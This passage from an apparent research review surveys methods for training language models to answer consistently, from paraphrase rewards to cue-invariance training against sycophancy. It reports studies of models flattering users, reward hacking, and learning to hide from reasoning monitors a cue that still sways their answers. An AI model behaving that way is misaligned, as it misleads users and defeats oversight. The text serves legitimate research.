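The accuracy term above requires questions with known answers. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) describes Con-RAG, a reinforcement learning method that can also train without known answers. It applies to systems that search a document collection and give the model the results along with the question.

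These systems can retrieve different documents when a question is reworded. Across six sets of questions, the average overlap between the documents retrieved for two wordings ranged from only 27% to 52%. Giving the model the same documents for every wording removed some of the inconsistency. On the Natural Questions set, a second language model judged that two answers gave the same information 53% of the time when the documents could vary and 68% of the time when they were fixed.

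Con-RAG writes several paraphrases of each question, six in the main experiments, and samples four responses to each. A response's reward is its average similarity to the responses for the other wordings:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{1}{(n-1)\,g}\sum_{u \neq i}\sum_{m=1}^{g} \text{sim}(o_{ij}, o_{um})$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is response $j$ to wording $i$, $n$ is the number of wordings, and $g$ is the number of responses to each. To save computation, the researchers compared each response with one response from each of three other wordings. They measured similarity with BLEU, a score based on shared words and short phrases.

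Suppose a question has three wordings with two responses each. The first and third wordings produce "Paris" every time, while the second produces "Paris" once and "Lyon" once. Under the second wording, "Paris" matches all four responses to the other wordings and gets a reward of 1, while "Lyon" gets 0, so training makes "Paris" more likely. But the algorithm compares a response's reward only with the rewards of other responses to the same wording. If the second wording had produced "Lyon" twice, both responses would have received 0, and training on them would not have made "Paris" more likely. The reward therefore acts directly only on wordings that produce different answers across responses. If the model consistently gives one answer to one wording and a different answer to another, training can correct the disagreement only indirectly, through changes that other examples make to the shared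 weights.

The researchers tested the agreement and accuracy rewards separately by training a small Qwen model on trivia questions:

| Reward | Exact right answers | Agreement across wordings |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.0% | 73.0% |
| Agreement only | 51.5% | 79.0% |
| Accuracy only | 54.0% | 75.0% |
| Both | 60.0% | 81.8% |

Rewarding only agreement, with no reference answers, raised accuracy by 9.5 percentage points. The paper attributes this to correct answers being more likely than invented ones to recur across wordings and documents. But the training also rewards mistakes that the model repeats, just as majority voting can select them.

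The agreement-only run did not collapse as the medical model had. A model can easily drift into answering "yes" to every yes-or-no question because "yes" is already a likely answer to each one, but trivia questions have no such common answer. This difference may only delay collapse, since the mathematics model that Shafayat and colleagues trained on majority votes eventually gave the same answer to every problem.

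For questions that need an answer of several sentences, the researchers rewarded only agreement, but added a KL divergence penalty for moving too far from the original model. They describe collapse here as answers sharing more and more words while a judge finds them less consistent and less accurate. Ordinary fine-tuning on reference answers produced this pattern on Natural Questions. Word overlap rose from 14% to 37%, but agreement in content fell from 53% to 36% and accuracy from 61% to 22%. With Con-RAG, agreement in content rose to 59% and accuracy was 59%.

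Con-RAG's gains also did not depend on making answers use the same words. When the researchers replaced BLEU, which measures word overlap, with a measure that counts different wordings of the same meaning as a match, the answers shared fewer words but agreed in content about as much.

To test transfer, they trained a Llama model on one of two question sets and tested it on the other. One of the sets, ELI5, contains questions that call for a simple explanation.

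| Tested on | Trained on | Agreement in content | Judged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELI5 | Nothing | 62.8% | 74% |
| ELI5 | Natural Questions | 69.5% | 74% |
| ELI5 | ELI5 | 72.7% | 78% |
| Natural Questions | Nothing | 53.2% | 61% |
| Natural Questions | ELI5 | 56.8% | 57% |
| Natural Questions | Natural Questions | 59.3% | 59% |

Training on one set and testing on the other gave about 60–70% of the gain in agreement that came from training and testing on the same set. The model had therefore learned something about handling paraphrases in general. The experiment did not test whether its answers also became more consistent under negation or implication.

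### Agreement across languages

A translated question is a kind of paraphrase, and models often answer it differently. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, combine a model's original answers in two languages into targets and train the model towards them. If $p_a$ is the original probability of answer $a$ in English and $q_a$ its probability in Swahili, the targets are

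$$\text{English: } \; \propto\, p_a\, q_a^{\,\beta_1} \qquad\qquad \text{Swahili: } \; \propto\, q_a\, p_a^{\,\beta_2}$$

where $\propto$ means that the values are rescaled to sum to 1. The settings $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ determine how much each language moves towards the other, and the researchers keep their product at 1.

For example, a model might give option A of a two-option question a probability of 0.9 in English and 0.4 in Swahili. With both settings at 1, the products for A and B are 0.36 and 0.06, so the target for A is 0.86 in both languages. The language in which the model is more confident has more influence. The model is also less likely to collapse into answering "A" to everything, because a fixed copy of the original model sets a separate target for each question, and always answering "A" would miss most of them.

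Liu and colleagues tested the method on nine models and three question sets, covering 26 languages. They measured consistency by how similarly a model ranks the possible answers in two languages. When they trained models on English and one other language at a time, average consistency on a general-knowledge exam rose by 5–13 points, depending on the model. Accuracy in the other languages rose by up to 8.5 percentage points, and English accuracy changed little.

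Agreement also increased in subjects far from the training topic. The researchers trained one Qwen model on 390 questions about high-school microeconomics and tested it on other subjects in the same exam. Consistency rose by 10.9 points in anatomy, 10.3 in medical genetics and 11.4 in college mathematics. The model can't have learned anatomy from microeconomics questions, so it must have learned a more general way of treating the two languages alike. Part of what it learned may be specific to the exam, where every answer is a letter from A to D.

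A small experiment with freely written solutions gives weaker evidence that fine-tuning makes answers agree. After reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems in English and Chinese, the overlap between the problems one Qwen model solved in each language rose from 84.7% to 86.9%. The model's accuracy also rose in both languages, which by itself tends to increase the overlap.

For languages in which a model performs poorly, the choice of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ matters a great deal. The results for English and Swahili were as follows:

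| Which language moves more | Consistency | Change in English accuracy | Change in Swahili accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.4 | – | – |
| Equal settings | 59.2 | −4.8 points | +2.3 points |
| Swahili ($\beta_1 = 0.1$, $\beta_2 = 10$) | 56.6 | Slight rise | +4.2 points |
| English ($\beta_1 = 10$, $\beta_2 = 0.1$) | 59.5 | −11.7 points | +0.2 points |

The setting that lowered English accuracy the most also produced the highest consistency, so a developer who looked only at the consistency score would have chosen it.

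The unequal settings can also leave the model more confident in one language than in the other. In the example with two options, the setting that mostly moves Swahili gives A a target of 0.90 in English and almost exactly 1 in Swahili. The model still scores as consistent because the options rank in the same order in both languages. If the model had a single belief, its confidence should not depend on the language of the question.

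Liu and colleagues warn that enforcing agreement too strictly could erase real differences between cultures, because the correct answer to some questions depends on where the speaker lives.

### Training on answers that the model itself accepts

Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, trained models to agree with their own judgements. Their opening example is that ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. The method has three steps:

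1. Ask the model a question, then ask the same model to judge its answer.
2. Keep only the pairs in which the answer and the judgement agree.
3. Fine-tune the model on both halves of each remaining pair. The improved model can then produce pairs for another round.

A model that approves of everything would pass a simple version of this filter. To prevent this, Li and colleagues ask the model for a deliberately wrong answer about half the time on some tasks, and the consistent judgement of such an answer is "False". On other tasks, they ask the model to choose between its answer and an alternative, shown in random order. Either way, a model that always gives the same judgement is consistent only half the time. Most of the yes-or-no tests that Mancoridis and Hitzig used lack this protection.

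The researchers applied the method to Alpaca-30B, an early open model, on six tasks that included arithmetic, trivia and rewriting a sentence in a given style. Average consistency rose from 60%, not far above chance, to about 93%. GPT-4, without this training, scored 76% on five of the tasks. Alpaca's answers and judgements also became more accurate, although the researchers did not give it the correct answers during training.

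A simple calculation shows how filtering can have this effect. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, then correctly judges 80% of both its right and its wrong answers. The right answers it accepts make up 56% of the total and the wrong ones 6%, so about 90% of the accepted answers are right. This benefit depends on the model rejecting its wrong answers. If it accepted all of them, and still accepted 80% of its right ones, only 65% of the accepted answers would be right. Training on those would be worse than training on the unfiltered answers, 70% of which are right.

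The training covered one relation, between producing an answer and judging it, and Li and colleagues report that the improvement carried over to new tasks and domains. For example, models trained on other writing styles became more consistent at making a sentence humorous and recognising the humorous version. This is still the same relation, so it doesn't show that a model which accepts its own answer also accepts what the answer implies.

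### Turning a logical rule into a loss

The methods so far require two answers to match or to approve of each other. An implication is less strict, since "if A, then B" fails only when A is true and B is false. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, train a model to make such rules likely to hold. They use the semantic loss, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018:

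$$\mathcal{L}(\text{rule}) = -\log \sum_{z \text{ satisfies the rule}} \;\prod_i P(z_i)$$

Each $z$ is one combination of truth values for the statements in the rule, and $P(z_i)$ is the probability the model assigns to statement $i$ having its value in $z$. The sum is the probability that the rule holds.

One rule is that if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal. Suppose the model gives "a daffodil is a flower" a probability of 0.9 and "a daffodil is mortal" a probability of 0.4.

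| Flower | Mortal | Probability | Rule holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | Yes |
| True | False | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | No |
| False | True | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | Yes |
| False | False | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | Yes |

The rule holds with probability 0.46, so the loss is $-\log 0.46 = 0.78$. Raising "mortal" from 0.4 to 0.9 would cut the loss to 0.09, and so would lowering "flower" from 0.9 to 0.15. Logic alone does not determine which change is correct, but the second would make the model assign a probability of only 0.15 to a daffodil being a flower.

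The loss does favour changing one answer more than the other at first. If training could adjust each statement's log-odds separately, it would change those of B and A in the ratio $P(B)$ to $1 - P(A)$. Here the ratio is 0.4 to 0.1, so the log-odds of "mortal" would rise four times as fast as those of "flower" fell. In general, the answer that the model is less sure of moves more, much as an external solver gives up low-confidence answers first. This helps only if the confident answer is right. If a model gave "a swallow is a fish" 0.9 and "a swallow has gills" 0.4, training would mainly raise the probability of the second statement, which is also false.

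Calanzone and colleagues therefore combine rules with known facts. If a database lists "a daffodil is a flower" as true, only the first row of the table is acceptable. The probability of an acceptable row falls to 0.36, and the loss rises to 1.02. Lowering the probability of "flower" now raises the loss, so the model can reduce the loss only by accepting both statements.

The formula multiplies the probabilities as if the statements were independent, so it can penalise a model for being unsure even when its answers are consistent. For example, a model might not know whether an unfamiliar animal is a bird, but treat "it is a bird" and "it has feathers" as both true or both false. Each statement has a probability of 0.5, and the model never breaks the rule that birds have feathers. The formula still gives the rule a probability of 0.75 and a loss of 0.29. To remove the penalty, the model must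 become certain of at least one of the two answers. Calanzone and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independence can bias what a model learns.

### Do trained rules carry over to other facts and rules?

Calanzone and colleagues first compared their method with ConCoRD, using the smaller Macaw model and BeliefBank's facts. They drew the training facts from a set about seven entities and tested on 12,636 facts about 85 entities. The training rules covered kinds of things, such as birds, so they also applied to the new entities.

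| Method | F1 on test facts | Implication consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw without changes | 81 | 83% |
| Macaw with ConCoRD's solver | 91 | 91% |
| Ordinary training on a few facts | 3 | 72% |
| Semantic loss on the same facts plus rules | 96 | 99% |
| Ordinary training on 75% of the full training set | 97 | 98% |
| Semantic loss on 75% of the full training set | 95 | 98% |

Ordinary training on a few facts failed because about 90% of BeliefBank's facts are false, and the model learned to label almost everything false. The rules corrected this by supplying what followed from the few true facts. With more facts, ordinary training did just as well, so the rules mainly made up for missing data. The researchers think the close similarity between the training and test facts helped the results carry over.

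A second experiment tested whether training on one relation improves others. Pres and colleagues hope that it will, and shared beliefs would make this more likely. Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on negation, on implication with known facts, or on both, then tested every version on all the relations, including reverse implication, the rule that if A implies B and B is false, A must be false too.

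| Trained on | F1 on facts | Negation | Implication | Reverse implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 | 34% | 45% | 48% |
| Negation | 22 | 48% | 14% | 68% |
| Implication with known facts | 98 | 1% | 99% | 52% |
| Both | 75 | 82% | 76% | 82% |

After training on implication, the model almost never broke an implication rule, but it gave a statement and its denial the same answer 99% of the time. It may have ignored the word "not" or given almost every statement the same answer. Training on negation cut implication consistency from 45% to 14%.

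Training on one relation sometimes improved another. Training on negation raised reverse implication by 20 points, perhaps because reverse implication also involves negated statements. But anyone who accepts that an albatross is a bird because it has feathers should reject the statement that it is not a bird. The implication scores therefore did not come from beliefs that also determined how the model answered negated statements.

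Training on both relations gave the best average score but somewhat lower scores on facts and implication. The researchers recommend combining all the constraints when the intended use is unclear. The training also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 52 to 62. The researchers consider this increase harmless.

They also tested whether facts about a category spread to its members. They trained Llama-2-7B on the properties of six broad entities, such as dogs, cats and boats, then asked it about 432 narrower kinds. The F1 score for inherited properties rose from 21 to 72. Consistency rose from 63% to 80% for implication and from 26% to 42% for negation, but fell from 84% to 59% for reverse implication, even though the training included all the constraints.

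Finally, they took the models trained on BeliefBank and tested them on chains of science statements, such as the steps from "the ice melts" to "the mass of the ice will not change". The models trained on implication, or on both implication and negation, broke fewer rules than the original model even in long chains, although their training included no rules of this kind. Training on negation alone did not help.

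### Training on written-out consequences

The semantic loss needs somebody to supply the rules. In Deductive Closure Training (DCT), the model supplies them by writing statements that follow from a given text. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, describe three steps:

1. **Writing.** The model receives a starting statement and writes several others that the statement implies or contradicts. The starting statement can come from a trusted source or from the model itself.
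2. **Choosing.** The model estimates how likely each statement is to be true. A program then finds the most probable combination of truth values in which accepting the starting statement means accepting its implications and rejecting its contradictions.
3. **Training.** The researchers fine-tune the model on the statements in that combination that are true. For fact-checking tasks, they also train it to label the others "false".

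Suppose the starting statement is "Country music originated in the United Kingdom", to which the model assigns a probability of 0.6. The model generates one implication, "The first country musicians were British" (0.2), and one contradiction, "Country music originated in the United States" (0.7). If the starting statement is true, the implication must be true and the contradiction false, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.036. If the starting statement is false, the most probable combination is that the implication is false and the contradiction is true, with a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.224. Because 0.224 is higher than 0.036, the program rejects the starting statement, even though the model initially gave it a probability of 0.6.

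This resembles what a solver does to a record, except that the result goes into the model's weights, as Kassner and colleagues had suggested for REFLEX. DCT checks less thoroughly than REFLEX because it compares each new statement only with the starting statement. After rejecting the United Kingdom as the birthplace of country music, the program can still accept both "Country music began in Tennessee" and "Country music began in Texas".

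Akyürek and colleagues show when training a model on its own text can improve it, for a simplified version of DCT without the consistency check. If the model's starting answers are right at least 80% of the time, then a correct starting answer must, on average, make the right answer to a related question at least $1/0.8 = 1.25$ times as likely. For example, if the model would otherwise answer a question correctly 40% of the time, it must do so 50% of the time after a correct starting answer. With 80% of starting answers correct, it would then still be right 40% of the time overall, even if it never answered correctly after a wrong start.

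The researchers tested Llama-2-7B on CREAK, a collection of true and false claims about people, places and things. DCT raised accuracy from 71.7% to 83.5% without being given any correct answers. Without the step that chooses a consistent combination, accuracy rose only to 77.5%. They also tested the model on 250 pairs of similar claims with opposite truth values, such as the claims that the actor Zendaya grew up in the United States and that she grew up in Scotland. The model accepted both claims in 34.4% of the pairs before training and 19.2% afterwards. The share of pairs in which it judged both claims correctly rose from 36.8% to 49.6%, so it still made a mistake on about half of them.

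A second test measured whether a new fact changes the answers that depend on it. If a model learns that Rishi Sunak has replaced Boris Johnson as prime minister, it should change its answer about who the prime minister's spouse is. The researchers taught the model made-up facts and asked questions that required combining each one with other knowledge. With 10 new facts, the model answered 0.7% of the questions correctly after training on the facts alone and 41.7% after training with the best version of DCT. With 1,000 new facts, the figures were 4.1% and 15.4%.

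The third test concerned reversed facts. A model trained on the sentence "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence" often cannot name Karen Lawrence's child.

| Kind of fact | Reversed questions, ordinary training | Reversed questions, DCT |
|---|---|---|
| Child and parent | 2.2% | 48.3% |
| Person to description | 3.7% | 10.7% |
| Description to person | 3.0% | 15.7% |

These gains do not necessarily mean that the model now uses a fact stored in one direction to answer questions in the other, because it could have written "Karen Lawrence's child is Jennifer Lawrence" in the first step and then trained on that sentence. Akyürek and colleagues chose a general prompt because they expected that a specialised one could trivially reproduce all the test questions. They did not supply the reversed facts, but the model's own training text may have contained many of them. DCT also generated only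 one layer of implications, without deriving further implications from those.

Even so, DCT can make a false fact affect more of a model's answers. Most of the new facts in the second test were deliberately false, and the researchers warn that others could use the method to train models on consistent misinformation. If DCT worked perfectly on a false fact, the model would have something close to a unified false belief.

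### Training on correct answers to logical questions

A model that answers every question correctly cannot contradict itself. Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, therefore train models on correct answers to statements built with "not", "and" and "or", without a consistency loss. Each statement comes with a list of facts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. The model has to decide whether the list supports the statement.

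They negate a true fact by replacing its object with a wrong one, for example by changing Vietnam's capital from Hanoi to a place in Iran, rather than by adding the word "not". The model counts as consistent if it accepts one version and rejects the other. This test is useful, but it wouldn't reveal the failure that Calanzone and colleagues found, in which a model gave the same answer to a statement and its explicit denial.

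Ghosh and colleagues trained three small models on facts from one database, Freebase, and tested them on Freebase and two other databases. Average accuracy across all tests rose from 69% to 88%, and average consistency from 74% to 88%. On "and" statements from NELL, a database not used in training, the larger of the two Llama models went from 38% to 89% accuracy and from 69% to 88% consistency.

Consistency fell for some "or" statements. On NELL, the smaller Llama model dropped from 95% to 78%. Its accuracy before training suggests that the first figure was so high because the model tended to answer "yes". It was right on 26% of "and" statements and 75% of "or" statements, almost exactly what it would score by answering "yes" to everything if the true and false parts were evenly mixed. A "yes" to an "or" statement is consistent whenever the model accepts at least one of its parts, so answering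 "yes" to most questions rarely causes a contradiction. Training that makes the model answer "yes" less often can therefore lower its consistency score.

The researchers also tested combinations that the training had not included, such as "p and (q or r)". On Freebase, fine-tuning raised the larger Llama model's accuracy on these statements from 53% to 82% and its consistency from 63% to 79%. On NELL, it raised consistency from 75% to 85% but lowered accuracy from 42% to 38%.

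These results are also limited evidence about belief because the prompt included lists of facts. The model could find the relevant facts there, so the training mainly taught it to compare statements with a text. A model could do this well and still contradict itself when answering from memory.

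## What changes when a model is trained to ignore misleading cues?

Take the question "What is 2 + 2? (A) 4 (B) 5". A user can ask it as it stands or add the remark "I think the answer is B". The remark has no bearing on the sum, so the answer should stay the same, but language models often switch to the option the user favours. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. Pres and colleagues describe it as a failure of invariance:

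$$f(g(x)) = f(x)$$

Cue-invariance training changes a model's weights so that $f(g(x)) = f(x)$ holds more often, where $x$ is the plain question, $g$ adds a misleading cue, and $f$ gives the model's answer. It resembles training on paraphrases, except that developers trust the answer to the plain question and train the model to give the same answer when the cue is present.

### Copying the response given without the cue

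The simplest method is Bias-Augmented Consistency Training (BCT), which Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced. The model first answers the plain question, and a program stores the whole response $y$, including any written reasoning. The program then adds the cue to the question and trains the model to produce the same response:

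$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{cue}}), \qquad y \sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{plain}})$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the weights before training. Suppose the stored response is just "A", and the remark lowers its probability to 0.55. The loss is then 0.60, and raising the probability to 0.95 cuts it to 0.05.

The method does not require knowing the correct answers. If the model answers a question wrongly without the cue, training teaches it to give the same wrong answer when the cue is present.

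Chua and colleagues tested nine kinds of biased reasoning. Training a model to ignore the cue behind one kind also reduced the other eight. But the method needs a version of the prompt without the cue, and for some cues no such version exists. For example, some models favour options in certain positions, and a multiple-choice question has to list its options in some order.

### Matching internal activations

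Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, proposed matching what happens inside the model instead. While a model reads a prompt, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its results to that list. Activation Consistency Training (ACT) makes these numbers similar for both versions of the question:

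$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\ell}\left[\left\| h_{\theta,t,\ell}(x_{\text{cue}}) - h_{\theta_0,t,\ell}(x_{\text{plain}}) \right\|^2\right]$$

where $h_{\theta,t,\ell}$ is the list for token $t$ after layer $\ell$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over tokens and layers. If a list had only two numbers, (3, 1) for the plain question and (2, 3) with the cue, the squared distance would be 1 + 4 = 5.

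The average covers only the final stretch of text that both prompts share. If the remark comes first, this stretch is the whole question and its options. The loss excludes the model's response, so it does not specify a target answer.

Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations could work. They ran the small model Gemma 2 2B on questions with a misleading cue and overwrote its activations with those from the same questions without the cue. The model then avoided the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49% without overwriting. Overwriting a single layer raised the rate to 65%.

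The 86% figure is close to the best possible, because this model gets 39% of the plain questions wrong. If those errors are spread evenly over three wrong options, the model would pick the suggested one 13% of the time even if it ignored the cue, and avoid it 87% of the time.

The researchers then trained five models on questions in which the user favours a wrong answer, and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The table gives the share of questions on which each model avoided the suggested wrong answer. The last column applies the same rough calculation to each model's error rate before training.

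| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT | Expected if the cue had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 87% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 97% |

Both methods helped the Gemma models about equally, but by this estimate they closed only a third to a little over half of the gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved less. Accuracy on the plain questions changed by no more than 2.5 percentage points.

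Using the model's own responses as targets mattered. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash on responses from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo lowered its accuracy on plain questions from 90.3% to 66.4%.

Although BCT and ACT had similar effects on the answers, they changed the model in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, ACT barely reduced BCT's loss, while BCT increased the distance between the activations for the two versions even though it made the responses more alike. Matching answers are therefore weak evidence that a model treats two questions as the same.

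### Matching only how often the model follows the cue

BCT trains a model to reproduce an entire response, but a developer may care only about whether the cue changed the answer. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a reinforcement learning method that targets only the cue's effect on the answer.

Suppose a model picks the cued option 40% of the time when the cue is present and 5% of the time when it is absent. Rate Matching rewards responses to the cued question for closing that gap:

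$$r_i = -(p_{\text{cue}} - p_{\text{plain}})(T_i - p_{\text{cue}})$$

where $p_{\text{cue}}$ and $p_{\text{plain}}$ are the two rates, and $T_i$ is 1 if response $i$ picks the cued option and 0 otherwise. A response that follows the cue gets $-0.35 \times 0.6 = -0.21$. Any other response gets $-0.35 \times (-0.4) = +0.14$. Once the two rates are equal, every response gets 0 and the pressure stops.

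The reward depends on nothing else in the response, so a model can mention, discuss and reject the user's remark without losing reward. Rate Matching also doesn't need a version without the cue, because it can match rates across several versions, such as different orders of the options.

Imran and colleagues compared Rate Matching with BCT on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B. They used six cues, each of which favours a wrong option:

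| Cue | What the model sees |
|---|---|
| Suggested answer | A remark that favours the option |
| Distractor fact | An irrelevant fun fact about the option |
| Distractor argument | Somebody else's argument for the option, with a request not to be biased by it |
| Post hoc | The option as the model's own earlier answer, followed by a request to explain its reasoning |
| Marked examples | Solved questions with a black square beside each right option, then a new question with the square beside a wrong one |
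| Wrong examples | Solved questions with wrong answers |

The researchers trained the model only on distractor arguments, using questions about logic and common sense. They then tested it with all six cues on much harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic problems. For each question, they sampled one response with the cue and one without, and counted how often the model picked the cued option in the first but not the second.

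Both methods reduced this switching on distractor arguments in both models, and BCT reduced it more. On the other five cues, the methods did equally well on average with Llama, but only Rate Matching reduced the average with GPT-OSS. BCT failed there mainly because it made the model more likely to defend a wrong answer placed in its own earlier turn.

Rate Matching needed only 64 training questions, whereas BCT needed about 2,000 to have a significant effect. But Rate Matching sampled 128 responses to each version of each question, or over 16,000 in total, so it used far more computation per question.

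### Why models stop mentioning a cue that still affects them

Imran and colleagues then checked how often the models mentioned the cue in responses where they had switched to the cued option. After BCT, both models mentioned it much less often, both for the trained cue and on average across the other five. The rate stayed close to the original when the researchers instead trained the models on two identical copies of the plain question, so fine-tuning in general did not cause the drop.

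A model can lower its BCT loss by no longer mentioning the user's opinion, even if that opinion still affects its answer. BCT trains the model towards a stored response to the plain question, which didn't include the opinion. The stored response therefore cannot contain a sentence such as "The user favours B, which seems reasonable", and training makes that sentence less likely, whatever answer follows it. Training also discourages a response that mentions the opinion, explains why it is wrong and answers A.

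This makes the response look better without removing the influence of the user's opinion. Before training, someone reading the reasoning could see that influence and distrust the answer. After training, the same wrong answer may come with reasoning that seems to be only about the question. Imran and colleagues call this obfuscation. It is a particular problem for people who monitor models by reading their reasoning.

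The mention rate could also have fallen without any concealment. Some switches happen by chance, because the researchers compared single random responses. If a model picks an option 20% of the time with or without the cue, it will appear to switch towards it on 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of questions. In those cases, the cue had no influence for the model to report. If BCT removed many of the switches caused by the cue, chance switches would make up a larger share of those left, which would lower the mention rate.

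Two results suggest that this is not the main cause. On GPT-OSS, BCT didn't reduce average switching on the five untrained cues, but mentions fell anyway. On Llama, Rate Matching reduced switching on those cues as much as BCT did, but mentions didn't fall significantly.

Rate Matching did not completely avoid the problem, because GPT-OSS also mentioned the trained cue less often after this training. If nearly every response that mentions an argument also follows it, rewarding the model for not following the argument also rewards it for not mentioning the argument. The reported rates count oblique references as mentions, so an ordinary reader would probably notice the cue's influence less often than those rates suggest.

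### Which internal component should match?

ACT compares the residual stream, but developers can also compare the parts of the network that write to it. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a block called the MLP then processes each token separately. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained models to match either attention or MLP activations across the two versions of the prompt. Attention matching compares how strongly each token draws on each earlier token, while MLP matching compares the activations inside the MLP blocks. Both methods changed only the weights of the attention layers, so MLP matching works by changing what information reaches the MLP blocks.

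A cue's effect is the rise it causes in the share of answers that pick the suggested option. The table shows how much of the original effect remained after training, averaged over five models. The last column comes from a separate test of agreement with users' opinions, where 50% means no sycophancy.

| What training matched | Effect left, held-out set | Effect left, MMLU | Sycophancy on opinion test |
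|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Whole response (BCT) | 78% | 95% | 78% |
| Residual stream (ACT) | 4% | 3% | 80% |
| MLP activations | 19% | 10% | 84% |
| Attention | 2% | 9% | 84% |

Matching internal components nearly eliminated the effect of suggested answers, but the models remained highly sycophantic on the opinion test. BCT's average on that test is lower mainly because one model, Gemma 3 27B, fell from 92% to 46%; the other four stayed above 80%. Training a model to ignore one kind of remark may therefore leave it agreeing with users in other situations.

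BCT did much worse here than in the experiments by Irpan and colleagues, where it performed about as well as ACT. The two groups used different training settings and measures, so it is unclear which method is generally better.

Gautam and colleagues also compared how the methods changed Gemma 3 4B's activations. They ran the same 300 prompts through the model before and after training and averaged the change, which gave a direction for each method. In a middle layer, the three internal methods had similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.75 in the attention output and 0.79 in the MLP output. BCT's direction was unrelated to these in that layer and partly opposed them in a later one.

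They then added each method's direction to the original model and subtracted the resulting change from the residual stream a few layers later. The effect on the answers almost disappeared for all four methods. They conclude that the residual stream carries the effect, but the network's design made this result likely, since later layers receive the output of earlier layers through that stream.

A more informative test copied activations from a trained model into the original. It used questions that the original model got wrong by following the suggestion and the trained model got right. Copying the residual stream at a single late layer from the ACT model corrected 78% of those answers.

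Three different training targets led to similar internal changes, and much of the benefit could be reproduced at one point in the network. This is better evidence of a common source than matching answers alone. But the answers share a way of discounting the user's suggestion, which does not connect the model's answer about a sum to its other answers about arithmetic. The evidence also comes from one small model, and Gautam and colleagues do not claim to have found the complete mechanism.

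### When the plain answer is already flawed

Cue-invariance training relies on the model behaving well when the cue is absent. Irpan and colleagues warn that it could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when the model is flawed from the start. They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to produce 108 deliberately flawed ones, each with one of four flaws:

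- **Reward hacking.** The model exploits weaknesses in how a task is scored, for example by writing a program that contains the expected test results instead of computing them.
- **Emergent misalignment.** Training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, here risky financial advice, makes the model behave harmfully on unrelated questions.
- **Spurious correlation.** The model treats any mention of "ambiance" in a restaurant review as a sign of a good rating.
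- **Sycophancy.** The model confirms a user's wrong answer about the greatest common divisor of two numbers.

They then applied seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT. The other five fine-tune the flawed model on its own responses, which each method selects or alters differently. One keeps the response the model was most confident in, and another has a separate model rank responses generated by different procedures. A third keeps answers that agree across formats. In the fourth, the model revises a draft, and in the fifth, it scores its own response.

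| Flaw | Runs in which the flaw became less common | Average change, BCT | Average change, ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | −13.2 points | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

The first column covers all seven methods. They usually reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, but made sycophancy more common in three runs out of four.

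The large reductions in reward hacking from BCT and ACT may have occurred partly because some models became less capable overall. The paper reports average MMLU scores of about 26% and 28% for models trained with these methods, close to the 25% expected from guessing, compared with about 52% for the other five. The paper's tables of general ability do not fully agree with each other, so it is uncertain how much ability the models lost.

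### When does choosing the best-scoring answer amplify a flaw?

Africa and Mani derive a condition for methods that generate several responses and keep the one that scores highest on a measure such as the model's confidence. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that a response with score $s$ is flawed. If $\eta$ never falls as the score rises, the chosen response is at least as likely to be flawed as a random one, and drawing more candidates cannot lower that probability. If $\eta$ never rises with the score, neither choosing the top response nor drawing more candidates can make a flawed response more likely.

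Suppose half of a model's responses get a high score and half a low score, and that 60% of the high-scoring ones and 20% of the low-scoring ones are flawed. A random response is flawed 40% of the time. With three candidates, at least one gets a high score with probability 7/8, so the chosen response is flawed with probability

$$\tfrac{7}{8} \times 0.6 + \tfrac{1}{8} \times 0.2 = 0.55$$

If the two percentages were swapped, choosing the best of three would lower the rate from 40% to 25%.

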